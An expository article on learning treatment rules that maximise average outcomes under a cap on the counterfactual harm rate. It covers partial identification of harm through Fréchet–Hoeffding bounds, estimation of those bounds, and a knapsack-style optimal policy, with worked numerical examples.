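# Learning decision rules that maximise reward under a harm-rate limit when the harm rate is only partially identified

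## What does it mean for a decision rule to harm someone?

Policy learning is the part of statistics that uses records of past treatments and outcomes to decide who should receive a treatment in future. It produces a decision rule, or policy, which is a function that takes a person's observed features, such as age or test results, and returns whether to treat them. Most examples come from medicine, where a decision rule is usually called an individualised treatment rule, but a treatment can be any intervention. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025) mention training programmes for the unemployed, campaigns to raise voter turnout and eligibility rules for welfare in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*.

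Most methods look for the policy with the best average outcome. Such a policy can raise the average while making some people worse off than if it had left them alone, which conflicts with the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, turned the maxim into a formal criterion for policy learning. They and Wu and colleagues both look for the policy with the best average outcome among those that harm no more than a chosen share of people.

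### Two outcomes for every person

Suppose the outcome is binary, where 1 is good (the patient survives, the jobseeker finds work) and 0 is bad. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome they would have with treatment, and Y(0), the outcome they would have without it. We observe only one of the two, because a person either gets the treatment or does not. The notation assumes that the treatment has only one version and that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

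Two binary outcomes make four kinds of people. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, label them by what treatment would be for each:

| | Good outcome without treatment, Y(0) = 1 | Bad outcome without treatment, Y(0) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome with treatment, Y(1) = 1 | Harmless | Useful |
| Bad outcome with treatment, Y(1) = 0 | Harmful | Useless |

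Treatment harms the people in the lower left cell, who would have done well without it and do badly with it. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, write this as Y(1) < Y(0) for a given person. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, base their statistical measure of harm on that account.

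A treated patient who dies may belong to the "harmful" cell or the "useless" one. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the observed outcome is the same in both cases, although a doctor may well think the first much worse.

### Average effects and where they come from

Write X for a person's features and x for a particular value of them. Among people with features x, let μ1(x) be the chance of a good outcome with treatment and μ0(x) the chance without it. The average effect at x is the difference,

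τ(x) = μ1(x) − μ0(x),

which the literature calls the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE.

To estimate τ(x) one needs treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike. In a randomised trial something like a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so the two sets of people differ only by chance. Hospital records give no such assurance. If doctors keep a drug for their sickest patients, treated patients may fare worse than untreated ones even though the drug works. Analysts of such records therefore usually assume unconfoundedness. With T for the treatment a person actually received, the assumption is

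(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | X,

meaning that among people with the same features, receiving treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. A randomised trial meets this condition by design. In observational data it holds only if X includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the data themselves cannot confirm that. Analysts add a milder condition, overlap: at every x, people had some chance of treatment and some chance of going without.

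Given both conditions, μ1(x) is the success rate among treated people with features x, and μ0(x) is the success rate among untreated people with the same features. We can therefore estimate both rates and τ(x).

### Reward, and the harm it can hide

Let π(x) be the probability with which a policy treats someone with features x. Many policies use only the values 0 and 1. The reward of a policy is the average outcome if everyone receives what the policy assigns:

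R(π) = E[π(X)Y(1) + (1 − π(X))Y(0)] = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)τ(X)].

The term E[Y(0)] is the population's expected outcome with no treatment, and it does not depend on the policy. Maximising reward therefore means maximising E[π(X)τ(X)], so the best policy treats everyone whose τ(x) is above zero and nobody else.

Wu and colleagues use two groups to show that this rule overlooks harm. In one group a drug helps 80% of people and harms the other 20%. In the other group it helps 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both, so maximising reward means treating both groups, with no preference between them, even though the drug harms people only in the first.

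The arithmetic is general. Define the conditional harm rate h(x) and the conditional benefit rate b(x) as the shares of people with features x in the "harmful" and "useful" cells:

h(x) = P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 | X = x),

b(x) = P(Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1 | X = x).

People who do well with treatment are either in the "harmless" cell or in the "useful" one, so μ1(x) is the harmless share plus b(x). People who do well without treatment are either in the "harmless" cell or in the "harmful" one, so μ0(x) is the harmless share plus h(x). Subtracting cancels the harmless share and leaves

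τ(x) = b(x) − h(x).

An average effect is thus a net figure, and the same net figure can arise with a lot of harm or with none. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example in which the four cells of the table are equally full, so treatment helps a quarter of people, harms another quarter and has an average effect of zero. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, take a group in which treatment helps 60% and harms 40%. The average effect is 0.2, which is positive, so a reward maximiser treats the whole group. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, retell the most debated example, which comes from Mueller and Pearl. A drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men, but it saves 28% of women and kills none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

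Richens and colleagues prove the same identity for any outcomes that can be assigned a utility. The gain in expected utility over not acting equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between two actions when one has more expected harm and exactly as much more expected benefit. Some people think this indifference is proper, and whether harm in this sense should guide decisions at all is disputed.

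### The harm rate and the harm limit

A policy harms only the people it treats, so its harm rate is the conditional harm rate averaged over the population, with each person weighted by the probability of treatment:

H(π) = E[π(X)h(X)].

Kallus calls the same quantity the fraction negatively affected. The decision maker picks a harm limit λ, the highest harm rate they will accept, and the problem becomes

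maximise R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ λ.

With λ = 0.05, for instance, a policy may harm at most 5% of people.

That 5% is a share of everyone, including the people whom the policy leaves untreated. Jin and Egami define the harm rate as the probability that a new person both receives the treatment and does worse than they would have done without it. If a policy meets the limit λ, applying it to m new people harms at most λm of them in expectation. Jin and Egami also note that a policy can meet the limit trivially by treating only a random 5% of people. Its harm rate could not exceed 5% even if the treatment harmed everyone who received it, but the policy would be nearly useless.

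Because the harm rate is measured over the whole population, a policy that treats a tenth of the population can harm half of the people it treats and still comply with λ = 0.05, whereas a policy that treats everybody can harm only one in twenty. The limit also doesn't restrict how harm is distributed across groups. If the group with 80% helped and 20% harmed makes up a tenth of the population, treating all of it adds only 0.02 to the harm rate, although each member has a one-in-five risk of harm. A decision maker who objects to that can impose the limit within each group, an extension that Jin and Egami discuss.

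### Harmed compared with what?

The definitions so far use no treatment as the baseline, and a different baseline gives a different harm rate. Kallus defines harm more generally, for a change from any existing policy π0 to a new policy π1. The change harms a person if their outcome would have been good under π0 and is bad under π1. Setting π0 to "treat nobody" gives H(π) again.

A policy's harm rate depends on the baseline, even when the patients and their outcomes are the same. In the group where the drug helps 60% and harms nobody, a policy of withholding the drug from everyone has a harm rate of zero if the baseline is no treatment, because it changes nothing. If the drug is already standard care and everyone in the group now gets it, the same policy harms 60% of them.

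Scauda and colleagues hold that one has to specify a reference policy, because "harm is inherently relative", and they frame the whole problem as changing a policy already in use. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline to fit the context, such as placebo when assessing the harm a medicine does and standard clinical practice when assessing whether a doctor was negligent. Where several treatments exist, Sawant and Stensrud measure harm against the current standard of care. From here on, the baseline is no treatment unless stated otherwise.

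### Side effects and bad outcomes are different things

In ordinary speech, a drug that sometimes lowers blood sugar too far has a harmful side effect. *Learning Optimal Personalized Treatment Rules in Consideration of Benefit and Risk* (Wang, Fu and Zeng, 2018) deals with this kind of harm. It uses data from a randomised trial of insulin treatments for type 2 diabetes to look for the rule with the greatest clinical benefit, subject to a cap on the average risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). This is formally close to the problem above, since both maximise one quantity while keeping another under a limit. But hypoglycaemia is a separate outcome that the trial recorded for each patient, so its rate under each treatment can be estimated. In the harm-rate problem, reward and harm both come from the same outcome, and harm depends on two values of that outcome that are never observed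 together.

These two kinds of harm are easy to confuse. Wu and colleagues motivate their work with Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, it cut deaths within 28 days by about 6 percentage points, from 31% in the control group. A separate analysis linked it to a 1.5-point rise in serious bleeding. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. Bleeding is a measurable side effect, so a cap like the one in the diabetes study would suit it. Harm in the sense of h(x) would instead refer to patients who died on Xigris but would have lived without it. There could be such patients even though the overall death rate fell, and no record identifies them.

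A bad outcome after treatment is also not the same as harm, because it might have happened anyway. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, limit treatment risk, the share of treated people whose outcome is bad. In their illustration, half of treated 80-year-olds have a bad outcome, but 80% of the same group would have one without treatment. Treatment risk is still useful, for example when a therapy is so gruelling that giving it to people who gain nothing is objectionable in itself. However, it is calculated only among treated people and doesn't compare their outcomes with what would have happened without treatment.

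An example from Richens and colleagues shows how the two measures differ. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease, so 20% die in all. Another treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The treatment risk and the death rate are both 0.2 for each treatment, but the harm rates differ. The first treatment has a harm rate of 0 because nobody who took it would have been better off without it. If the second kills without regard to who would have survived untreated, its harm rate is 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have died anyway.

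### An example with three groups

An imaginary population has three groups, A, B and C, and group membership is the only observed feature. A large randomised trial has measured the success rates with and without treatment.

| Group | Share of population | μ0 | μ1 | τ | Reward gained by treating the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| B | 30% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
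| C | 30% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The last column is the group's share of the population multiplied by its average effect. If nobody gets the treatment, the reward is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.56. Every τ is positive, so a reward maximiser treats everyone, which raises the reward by 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.015 = 0.195, to 0.755.

A harm limit adds a second line to the problem. With πA, πB and πC for the probability of treatment in each group, and hA, hB and hC for the groups' conditional harm rates, the task is to

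maximise 0.12 πA + 0.06 πB + 0.015 πC

subject to 0.4 hA πA + 0.3 hB πB + 0.3 hC πC ≤ λ.

If treatment harmed a tenth of group A, treating the whole group would add 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the harm rate, which is most of a 0.05 limit. The trial gives every number in the objective, but only a range for each of hA, hB and hC.

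## Why can no trial measure the harm rate, and how far can data bound it?

A randomised trial shows how often people do well with treatment and how often they do well without it. Since nobody is in both arms, it never shows how the two outcomes pair up in the same person. The harm rate depends on this pairing, which Scauda and colleagues call the "coupling".

### The trial gives the totals and leaves the cells open

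In group A of the three-group example, half do well without treatment and 80% do well with it. Treatment harms an unknown share h of the group.

| Group A | Good without treatment | Bad without treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good with treatment | 0.5 − h | 0.3 + h | 0.8 |
| Bad with treatment | h | 0.2 − h | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The trial supplies the totals, called the margins. Once h is known, the other three cells follow, but the trial does not determine h. If h is 0, treatment helps 30% of group A and harms nobody. If h is 0.2, it helps 50% and harms 20%. In both cases, the trial would show 80% success in the treatment arm and 50% in the control arm. Enrolling more people would give more precise estimates of the margins but still would not determine h.

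A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its exact value. The average effect is identified because it is the difference between two margins. The harm rate is only partially identified, meaning that the data can only narrow it to a range.

### Deriving the range

The range follows from the fact that no cell can be negative. For people with features x, the four cells are:

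- harmful: h(x)
- harmless: μ0(x) − h(x)
- useful: μ1(x) − μ0(x) + h(x)
- useless: 1 − μ1(x) − h(x)

The first and third cells put a floor under h(x), which must be at least 0 and at least μ0(x) − μ1(x). The second and fourth put a ceiling on it, at μ0(x) and at 1 − μ1(x). Together they give

max(0, μ0(x) − μ1(x)) ≤ h(x) ≤ min(μ0(x), 1 − μ1(x)).

The harm rate cannot exceed the share of people who would have done well without treatment, or the share who do badly with it. If treatment lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, it must have harmed at least 10% of people. These upper and lower limits are known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, although *Counting Defiers* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) also credits George Boole, who worked on the problem in 1854. The upper limit is the worst-case conditional harm rate, γ(x).

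So far this shows only that h(x) cannot lie outside the range. To show that the range cannot be narrowed, we need a population for each end that fits the trial data and has h(x) exactly at that end. To construct these populations, we give each person with features x a number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

For the lower end, suppose that a person does well without treatment if U is below μ0(x), and with treatment if U is below μ1(x). This reproduces both success rates. If μ1(x) is larger, everyone who does well without treatment also does well with it, so treatment harms nobody. If μ1(x) is smaller, treatment harms the people whose U lies between the two rates, a share of μ0(x) − μ1(x).

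The harm rate reaches its upper end if we keep the rule for the untreated outcome but reverse the rule for the treated outcome, so that a person does well with treatment if U is above 1 − μ1(x). The success rate with treatment is still μ1(x), but treatment now harms everyone whose U is below both μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x). Their share is the smaller of those two numbers.

The cells of the two populations are:

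| | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | max(0, μ0 − μ1) | min(μ0, 1 − μ1) |
| Harmless | min(μ0, μ1) | max(0, μ0 + μ1 − 1) |
| Useful | max(0, μ1 − μ0) | min(μ1, 1 − μ0) |
| Useless | 1 − max(μ0, μ1) | max(0, 1 − μ0 − μ1) |

Mixing the two populations in different proportions produces every value in between. Such bounds are called sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same data can narrow the range without a further assumption.

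The distance between the two ends is the smallest of μ0(x), 1 − μ0(x), μ1(x) and 1 − μ1(x). It is zero only if one of the success rates is 0 or 1. If a disease kills everyone who goes untreated, for example, treatment cannot make anyone's outcome worse. Kallus proves that the data identify the harm rate of any change from one policy to another only if, for almost everyone the two policies treat differently, the outcome under one of the two treatments is certain.

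### Why features narrow the range

For a policy π, the range for the harm rate is the average of the ranges at each x, weighted by the probability of treatment:

E[π(X) max(0, −τ(X))] ≤ H(π) ≤ E[π(X)γ(X)].

Both ends are attainable, because nothing in the data links the table for one group to the table for another. All groups could be at their worst case together. In the three-group example, treating everyone gives:

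| Group | Share | μ0 | 1 − μ1 | Range for h | Most it can add to the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.08 |
| B | 30% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 30% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.015 |

The harm rate of treating everyone is therefore between 0 and 0.185. With a limit of λ = 0.05, the trial cannot determine whether this policy complies.

Ignoring group membership gives a wider range. Across the whole population the success rate is 0.56 without treatment and 0.755 with it, so the upper bound is min(0.56, 0.245) = 0.245. The harm rate would equal this bound only if all of the 24.5% who do badly with treatment would have done well without it. The group figures rule that out, because in group B half do badly with treatment but only 30% do well without it, so at least 20% of the group do badly either way. They make up 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of the population,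 which is the difference between 0.245 and 0.185.

This follows from Jensen's inequality. The minimum of two quantities is concave, so the average of the groups' minimums cannot exceed the minimum of the averages. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to show that computing bounds within groups that share the same features, then averaging them, gives a range at least as tight at both ends as averaging first, including when outcomes are not binary.

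Not every feature tightens the bounds. The upper bound falls only if the ceiling is μ0(x) in some groups and 1 − μ1(x) in others, as it is when group B is compared with the other two. The lower bound rises only if the average effect is positive in some groups and negative in others. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate by 20 points in half of a population and lowers it by 20 points in the other half. The average effect over the whole population is zero, so the lower bound without features is also zero. With a feature that separates the two halves, the lower bound is 0.1, because the treatment must harm at least a fifth of the second half.

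### No proof of harm where the average effect is positive

In all three groups of the example, the range starts at zero, as it does wherever τ(x) is positive, because the lower bound is max(0, −τ(x)). A policy that maximises reward treats only people with positive τ(x), so the lower bound on its harm rate is always zero. A trial that records these features therefore cannot prove that such a policy harms anyone, however large the trial is and however many people the treatment harms.

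Jin and Egami give the example of a group in which treatment helps 60% and harms 40%, so the success rate is 0.6 with treatment and 0.4 without. A trial would find the same rates if treatment helped 20%, harmed nobody and made no difference to the rest. In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug cuts the death rate by 28 points among both women and men, so the trial results alone are consistent with the drug causing no deaths in either sex. Scauda and colleagues note that the 21% harm rate for men depends on a second, non-experimental dataset.

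The conclusion depends on which features the trial recorded. For example, a blood test might split group C into equal halves, with treatment raising the success rate from 0.85 to 0.98 in one half and lowering it from 0.95 to 0.92 in the other. The averages for the whole group are still 0.9 without treatment and 0.95 with it. But treatment must harm at least 3% of the second half, so the lower bound for group C rises from 0 to 0.015. The upper bound stays at 0.05 because the ceiling is 1 − μ1 in both halves. A policy that uses the blood test would stop treating the second half, and the lower bound on its harm rate would return to zero. Trial data can therefore prove harm only for a policy that treats some group in which the average effect is negative.

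A positive average effect also limits the worst case. The two ceilings, μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x), add up to 1 − τ(x), so the smaller of them is at most half of that:

γ(x) ≤ (1 − τ(x))/2.

Treatment therefore harms less than half of the people with features x whenever τ(x) is positive. If the average effect is 0.2, it harms at most 40% of them, the share in Jin and Egami's group. This guarantee is weak if the harm limit is 5%.

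### Harm from a wholesale change and from the best policy

Kallus derives sharp bounds on the harm rate of changing from any policy to any other and works out two cases in detail. In the first, everyone moves from no treatment to treatment, and the range is the one above with π(x) = 1 for every x.

The second case is the best policy that the features allow, which gives each person the option with the higher success rate at their x. Here Kallus takes as the baseline the opposite of whatever the policy assigns. The resulting quantity is the share of people for whom the policy makes the wrong choice. It includes people whom the policy treats to their detriment and also people whom it leaves untreated although treatment would have helped them. The lower bound is zero and the upper bound is

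E[min(μ0(X), 1 − μ0(X), μ1(X), 1 − μ1(X))].

This equals the width of the range for the wholesale change. In the three-group example, the best policy treats everyone, so the upper bound is 0.185 in both cases.

In a simulation in the same paper, Kallus generates outcomes from seven features and varies how well the features predict the outcomes. When the features predict nothing, all success rates are one half and the harm rate of the wholesale change can be anything from 0 to 0.5. As the features become more predictive, this range shrinks towards the single value 0.25. The range can't be checked against a true harm rate, because Kallus specifies only the two success rates at each x, not how the two potential outcomes are jointly distributed.

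### Estimating the bounds

The formulas use μ0(x) and μ1(x), which must be estimated from data, and the estimates can be poor when there are many features. The obvious method is to fit a model for both rates, put its predictions into the formula for the bound, and average over the sample. Errors in the model then directly cause errors in the bound, and the errors of flexible machine-learning models shrink slowly as the sample grows.

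Kallus estimates each bound in two steps. The upper bound averages the smaller of μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x), so the method first estimates the sign of 1 − μ0(x) − μ1(x) for each person, which determines the smaller term. It then averages the chosen terms, which is a standard problem in estimating treatment effects. The method starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the prediction errors among people who received the relevant option, weighting each person's error by the inverse of their chance of receiving that option. The lower bound works the same way, except that the method estimates the sign of τ(x) and averages −τ(x) where τ(x) is negative and zero elsewhere. The method divides the sample into parts and fits the models for each part on the others, so that it never evaluates a model on the data used to fit it.

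Slowly converging model estimates do little damage, for two reasons. First, the estimated sign is likely to be wrong only where the true quantity is close to zero, and there the two candidate terms are almost equal, so choosing the wrong one hardly changes the average. Second, errors in the outcome model affect the result only when multiplied by errors in the estimated chance of treatment. Under mild conditions, the usual confidence intervals for the bounds are valid in large samples if the errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, even though the intervals shrink at the faster rate of n^(−1/2). In a randomised trial the chance of treatment is known, so the outcome model only has to converge, at any speed.

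Signs that stay wrong however much data arrive widen the range but leave it valid. For the upper bound, a wrong sign selects the larger of two terms, which raises the bound. In group B it would select 0.5 instead of 0.3, raising the population bound from 0.185 to 0.245, the same value as without features. A wrong sign for τ(x) reduces the lower bound, because it either leaves out a group that treatment harms on average or subtracts the gain of a group that treatment helps. Kallus calls this validity despite wrong signs "double validity". It requires either the outcome model or the treatment probability to be correct, and a trial guarantees the latter.

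### Job counselling in France

Kallus applied the method to a large French experiment with unemployed people, who received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms. A good outcome was a job within six months. The analysis covered all six changes from one programme to another.

Moving everyone from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might make the change, particularly if it saved money. Without data on the jobseekers' characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed was zero for this change and for both changes from standard benefits to counselling. Including those characteristics made all three lower bounds positive, as well as the lower ends of their confidence intervals. Each change must therefore leave some people without a job who would otherwise have found one within six months.

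The characteristics did not predict employment very well, and the ranges remained wide. Across the six changes, the lower bounds ran from 0 to roughly 6% and the upper bounds from roughly 22% to 26%. For the best policy choosing between two of the programmes, the upper bound on the share of wrong choices was roughly 20% to 24%. The study showed that at least some of the changes would harm some jobseekers, but not whether the share harmed would be a few per cent or nearly a quarter. An official with a harm limit of 10% could not tell from these bounds whether a change would meet it.

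The method also does not identify which individuals are harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the people whose estimated τ(x) is zero or negative, since the lower bound comes entirely from them. The results apply only to the population the experiment studied. If the experiment left out some kinds of jobseeker, and the recorded features do not account for the difference, the range for all jobseekers is wider. Confounding in non-randomised data also widens the range.

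### What a small trial can reveal about its own participants

The claim that trial data carry no information about harm beyond the bounds needs one qualification, which concerns the people in the trial rather than the population they came from. Christy and Kowalski imagine a doctor with six patients who smoke. The doctor picks three at random and offers them money to quit. Two of the three offered money quit, as does one of the other three. Scaled up to all six, these results suggest that four would quit with the offer and two without it, so the offer deters zero, one or two patients who would otherwise have quit.

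There are 20 ways to pick three patients out of six. The result the doctor saw would have come from 8 of them if the payment puts nobody off, 6 if it puts off one patient, and 12 if it puts off two. The result is therefore most likely if the payment harms two patients, although all three cases have the same margins.

Christy and Kowalski acknowledge that this evidence is weak, and their applications show it. In an experiment with 115 online respondents, 82% agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out and 43% when they had to opt in. The upper bound on the share deterred by the opt-out default was 18%, which was also the most likely value, but the 95% credible set ran from 0 to 30%. In a trial that paid pregnant smokers to quit, the most likely number of women harmed was zero, but the credible range extended to 12% of the 612 participants.

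The evidence is of little use for policy learning anyway, because a decision rule is meant for future people. If the participants are a random sample from a larger population, the probability of the trial data depends only on that population's margins, so every harm rate within the bounds fits the data equally well.

### Which criteria trial data can settle

One might hope to find some other criterion that penalises harm and can still be calculated from trial data. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show exactly which criteria can. They consider a loss ℓ(d; y0, y1), which assigns a cost to decision d for a person whose outcome would be y0 without treatment and y1 with it. The average loss under a policy is its counterfactual risk. The loss is additive if it has the form

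ℓ(d; y0, y1) = w0(d, y0) + w1(d, y1) + c(y0, y1).

Each of the first two terms depends on only one of the potential outcomes. The last term may depend on both, but does not depend on the decision. The functions may also vary with the person's features, which the notation omits.

Koch and Imai prove that, under unconfoundedness and overlap, the data identify the difference in risk between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. Additivity is sufficient because the averages of w0 and w1 depend only on the margins, and c cancels when one policy's risk is subtracted from another's.

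With two options and a binary outcome, additivity comes down to one equation. Let Δ(y0, y1) be the extra loss from treating a person instead of leaving them alone. The loss is additive exactly when

Δ(0, 0) + Δ(1, 1) = Δ(1, 0) + Δ(0, 1).

Ordinary reward satisfies the equation. If the loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, treatment doesn't change the loss for people whose outcome is the same either way, so the left side is 0. Treatment raises the loss by 1 for a person it harms and lowers it by 1 for a person it helps, so the right side is also 0. A loss that counts harm, which is 1 when the policy treats someone whom treatment harms and 0 otherwise, fails because the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Adding a penalty for harm to ordinary reward also fails, because the left side is still 0 but the right side equals the penalty.

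Two imaginary towns illustrate the equation. In the first, treatment changes no one's outcome, and half of the people do well with or without it. In the second, treatment helps half of the people and harms the other half. A trial in either town would find a 50% success rate in both arms, so any criterion that can be evaluated from trial data alone must lead to the same recommendation for both towns. Yet treating everyone has a harm rate of 0 in the first town and 0.5 in the second.

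Looking only at differences between policies doesn't help with harm. The policy of treating nobody has a harm rate of zero, so subtracting that from another policy's harm rate leaves the rate unchanged.

Koch and Imai also prove that, with two options, every additive loss gives the same ranking of policies as some loss that depends only on the observed outcome. The asymmetric utilities of Ben-Michael and colleagues, under which killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, are additive only if the asymmetry disappears. A decision maker choosing between treating and not treating who gives harm any extra weight must therefore work with a range for the harm rate, or narrow it with assumptions or other data. The most drastic assumption, that treatment never harms anyone, makes every loss additive by setting the harm rate to zero in advance.

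## Who should be treated when harm rates are known, and when only the worst case is?

Suppose for the moment that a decision maker knows the conditional harm rate h(x) at every x, as well as the average effect τ(x). No trial supplies this knowledge, but the best policy in this ideal case has the same form as the best policy for someone who knows only the range of h(x). The problem is then to

maximise E[π(X)τ(X)] subject to E[π(X)h(X)] ≤ λ.

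### Spending a harm budget

Wu and colleagues sort people by the signs of τ(x) and h(x). Where τ(x) is zero or negative, treatment does not raise the reward and may do harm, so the best policy does not treat these people. Where τ(x) is positive and h(x) is zero, treatment raises the reward and harms nobody, so the best policy treats everyone in this group. Reward has to be weighed against harm only where τ(x) and h(x) are both positive.

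That choice is a continuous knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. They get the most value by packing the good with the highest value per kilogram first, then the next, until the bag is full. Here the goods are groups of people with the same features, the value is reward and the weight is harm. The decision maker ranks people by reward per unit of harm, τ(x)/h(x), and treats from the top until they reach the harm limit λ.

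In the three-group example, suppose treatment harms a tenth of groups A and B and nobody in group C.

| Group | τ | h | τ/h | Reward from treating the whole group | Harm from treating the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.05 | 0 | infinite | 0.015 | 0 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With λ = 0.05, the best policy treats all of C, which uses none of the allowed harm, and all of A, which uses 0.04. The remaining 0.01 is enough to treat a third of B. The gain is 0.015 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.155, compared with 0.195 for treating everyone.

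The ratio also separates the women and men in Mueller and Pearl's example. The average effect is 0.28 for both, but the drug kills no women and 21% of men, so the ratio is infinite for women and about 1.3 for men. Scauda and colleagues think it uncontroversial that women should get the drug first if there is not enough for everyone. If men make up half the population, treating all of them adds 0.105 to the harm rate, so a limit of 0.05 allows just under half of them to be treated.

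To see why no other policy does better, let β be the ratio τ(x)/h(x) in the group where the budget runs out, which is 2 in the three-group example, and call the ranking policy π\*. It treats everyone for whom τ(x) − βh(x) is positive and nobody for whom it is negative. Take any other policy π that respects the limit. At every x,

(π\*(x) − π(x)) (τ(x) − βh(x)) ≥ 0,

because π\* has the highest possible treatment probability where the second factor is positive and the lowest possible where it is negative. Averaging over the population and rearranging gives

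E[π\*(X)τ(X)] − E[π(X)τ(X)] ≥ β (H(π\*) − H(π)).

The policy π\* reaches the harm limit, so H(π\*) = λ, while H(π) is at most λ. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, so π cannot have a higher reward than π\*.

This is the argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which Scauda and colleagues use in their derivation. The lemma identifies the statistical test that detects a real effect as often as possible while keeping its false-alarm rate under a limit. That test ranks possible observations by a ratio of two probabilities and raises the alarm for the highest-ranked ones, moving down the ranking until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit. In the harm problem, reward replaces detection and harm replaces false alarms.

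### The price of harm

The number β is the price of harm. Once it is known, the ranking is no longer necessary, because the policy reduces to a test for each person: treat if

τ(x) − βh(x) > 0.

Since τ(x) is the benefit rate minus the harm rate, this is the same as treating when b(x) is larger than (1 + β)h(x). With β = 2, treatment has to help more than three people for each one it harms. It helps four in group A and exactly three in group B, so group B is on the boundary. Wu and colleagues call β a risk-aversion factor, though the decision maker doesn't choose it directly. It follows from λ and from how reward and harm are spread over the population.

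A lower harm limit is reached higher up the ranking, so β rises as λ falls. In the example, β is 2 for limits between 0.04 and 0.07, and 3 for limits below 0.04. β is also the rate at which the reward increases with λ. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the policy treat another third of group B, which adds 0.02 to the reward, twice the extra harm.

At some point a higher limit changes nothing. The policy that maximises reward alone treats everyone with a positive τ(x), and its harm rate is

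E[h(X) 1{τ(X) > 0}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In the example this is 0.07. If λ is at least that large, the limit does not bind, β is zero and the best policy treats everyone with a positive average effect. Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues covers both cases. A cost of treatment fits in easily: if treating a person costs c in units of reward, τ(x) − c replaces τ(x) throughout. A decision maker could also fix β first and accept whatever harm rate results, which amounts to weighing harm against benefit instead of limiting it.

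### Why large groups need a lottery

The example gave treatment to a third of group B, although its members all have the same recorded features. The theorem of Wu and colleagues has no such lottery. Their policy treats exactly the people with τ(x) − βh(x) > 0, where β solves

E[h(X) 1{τ(X) − βh(X) > 0}] = λ.

An exact solution exists if the left-hand side changes smoothly with β. This happens when a continuous feature such as blood pressure gives almost everyone a slightly different ratio, because raising β then removes people from treatment a few at a time. With a few large groups, the left-hand side falls in steps. In the example, it is 0.07 for β below 2, 0.04 from 2 until β reaches 3, and zero from 3 onward, so no β gives 0.05.

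The lottery fills the gap between steps. The probability of treatment in the boundary group is the unspent budget divided by the harm from treating the whole group:

p = (λ − E[h(X) 1{τ(X)/h(X) > β}]) / E[h(X) 1{τ(X)/h(X) = β}].

For group B this is (0.05 − 0.04)/0.03, or one third. The formula comes from work on monetary budgets. In *Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints*, Qiu, Carone and Luedtke (2022) maximise the average outcome under a cap on expected spending, and state the probability explicitly. They assume that treatment costs more than control by at least some fixed amount for everyone. But harm can be zero, as in group C, and the version by Scauda and colleagues then sets the ratio to infinity. *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (2025), which is about keeping people with HIV in care, also randomises,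 assigning the remaining treatments at random among people with equal average effects. Without a constraint there would be no reason to randomise, since treating everyone with a positive effect is already optimal.

The loss from leaving out the lottery depends on where the limit falls. At λ = 0.03 in the example, treating all of group A no longer fits within the limit, so a strict threshold policy treats only group C and gains 0.015. Skipping A and treating all of B and C also stays within the limit and gains 0.075. Treating C and a random three quarters of A gains 0.105. Ranking by τ(x)/h(x) guarantees the best result only if the policy can treat part of a group.

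### When only the worst case is known

In practice the decision maker knows at best the two success rates at each x, which give the range of h(x) but not its value. The pessimistic rule maximises reward while keeping the harm rate within λ for every joint distribution of the two potential outcomes that fits those rates.

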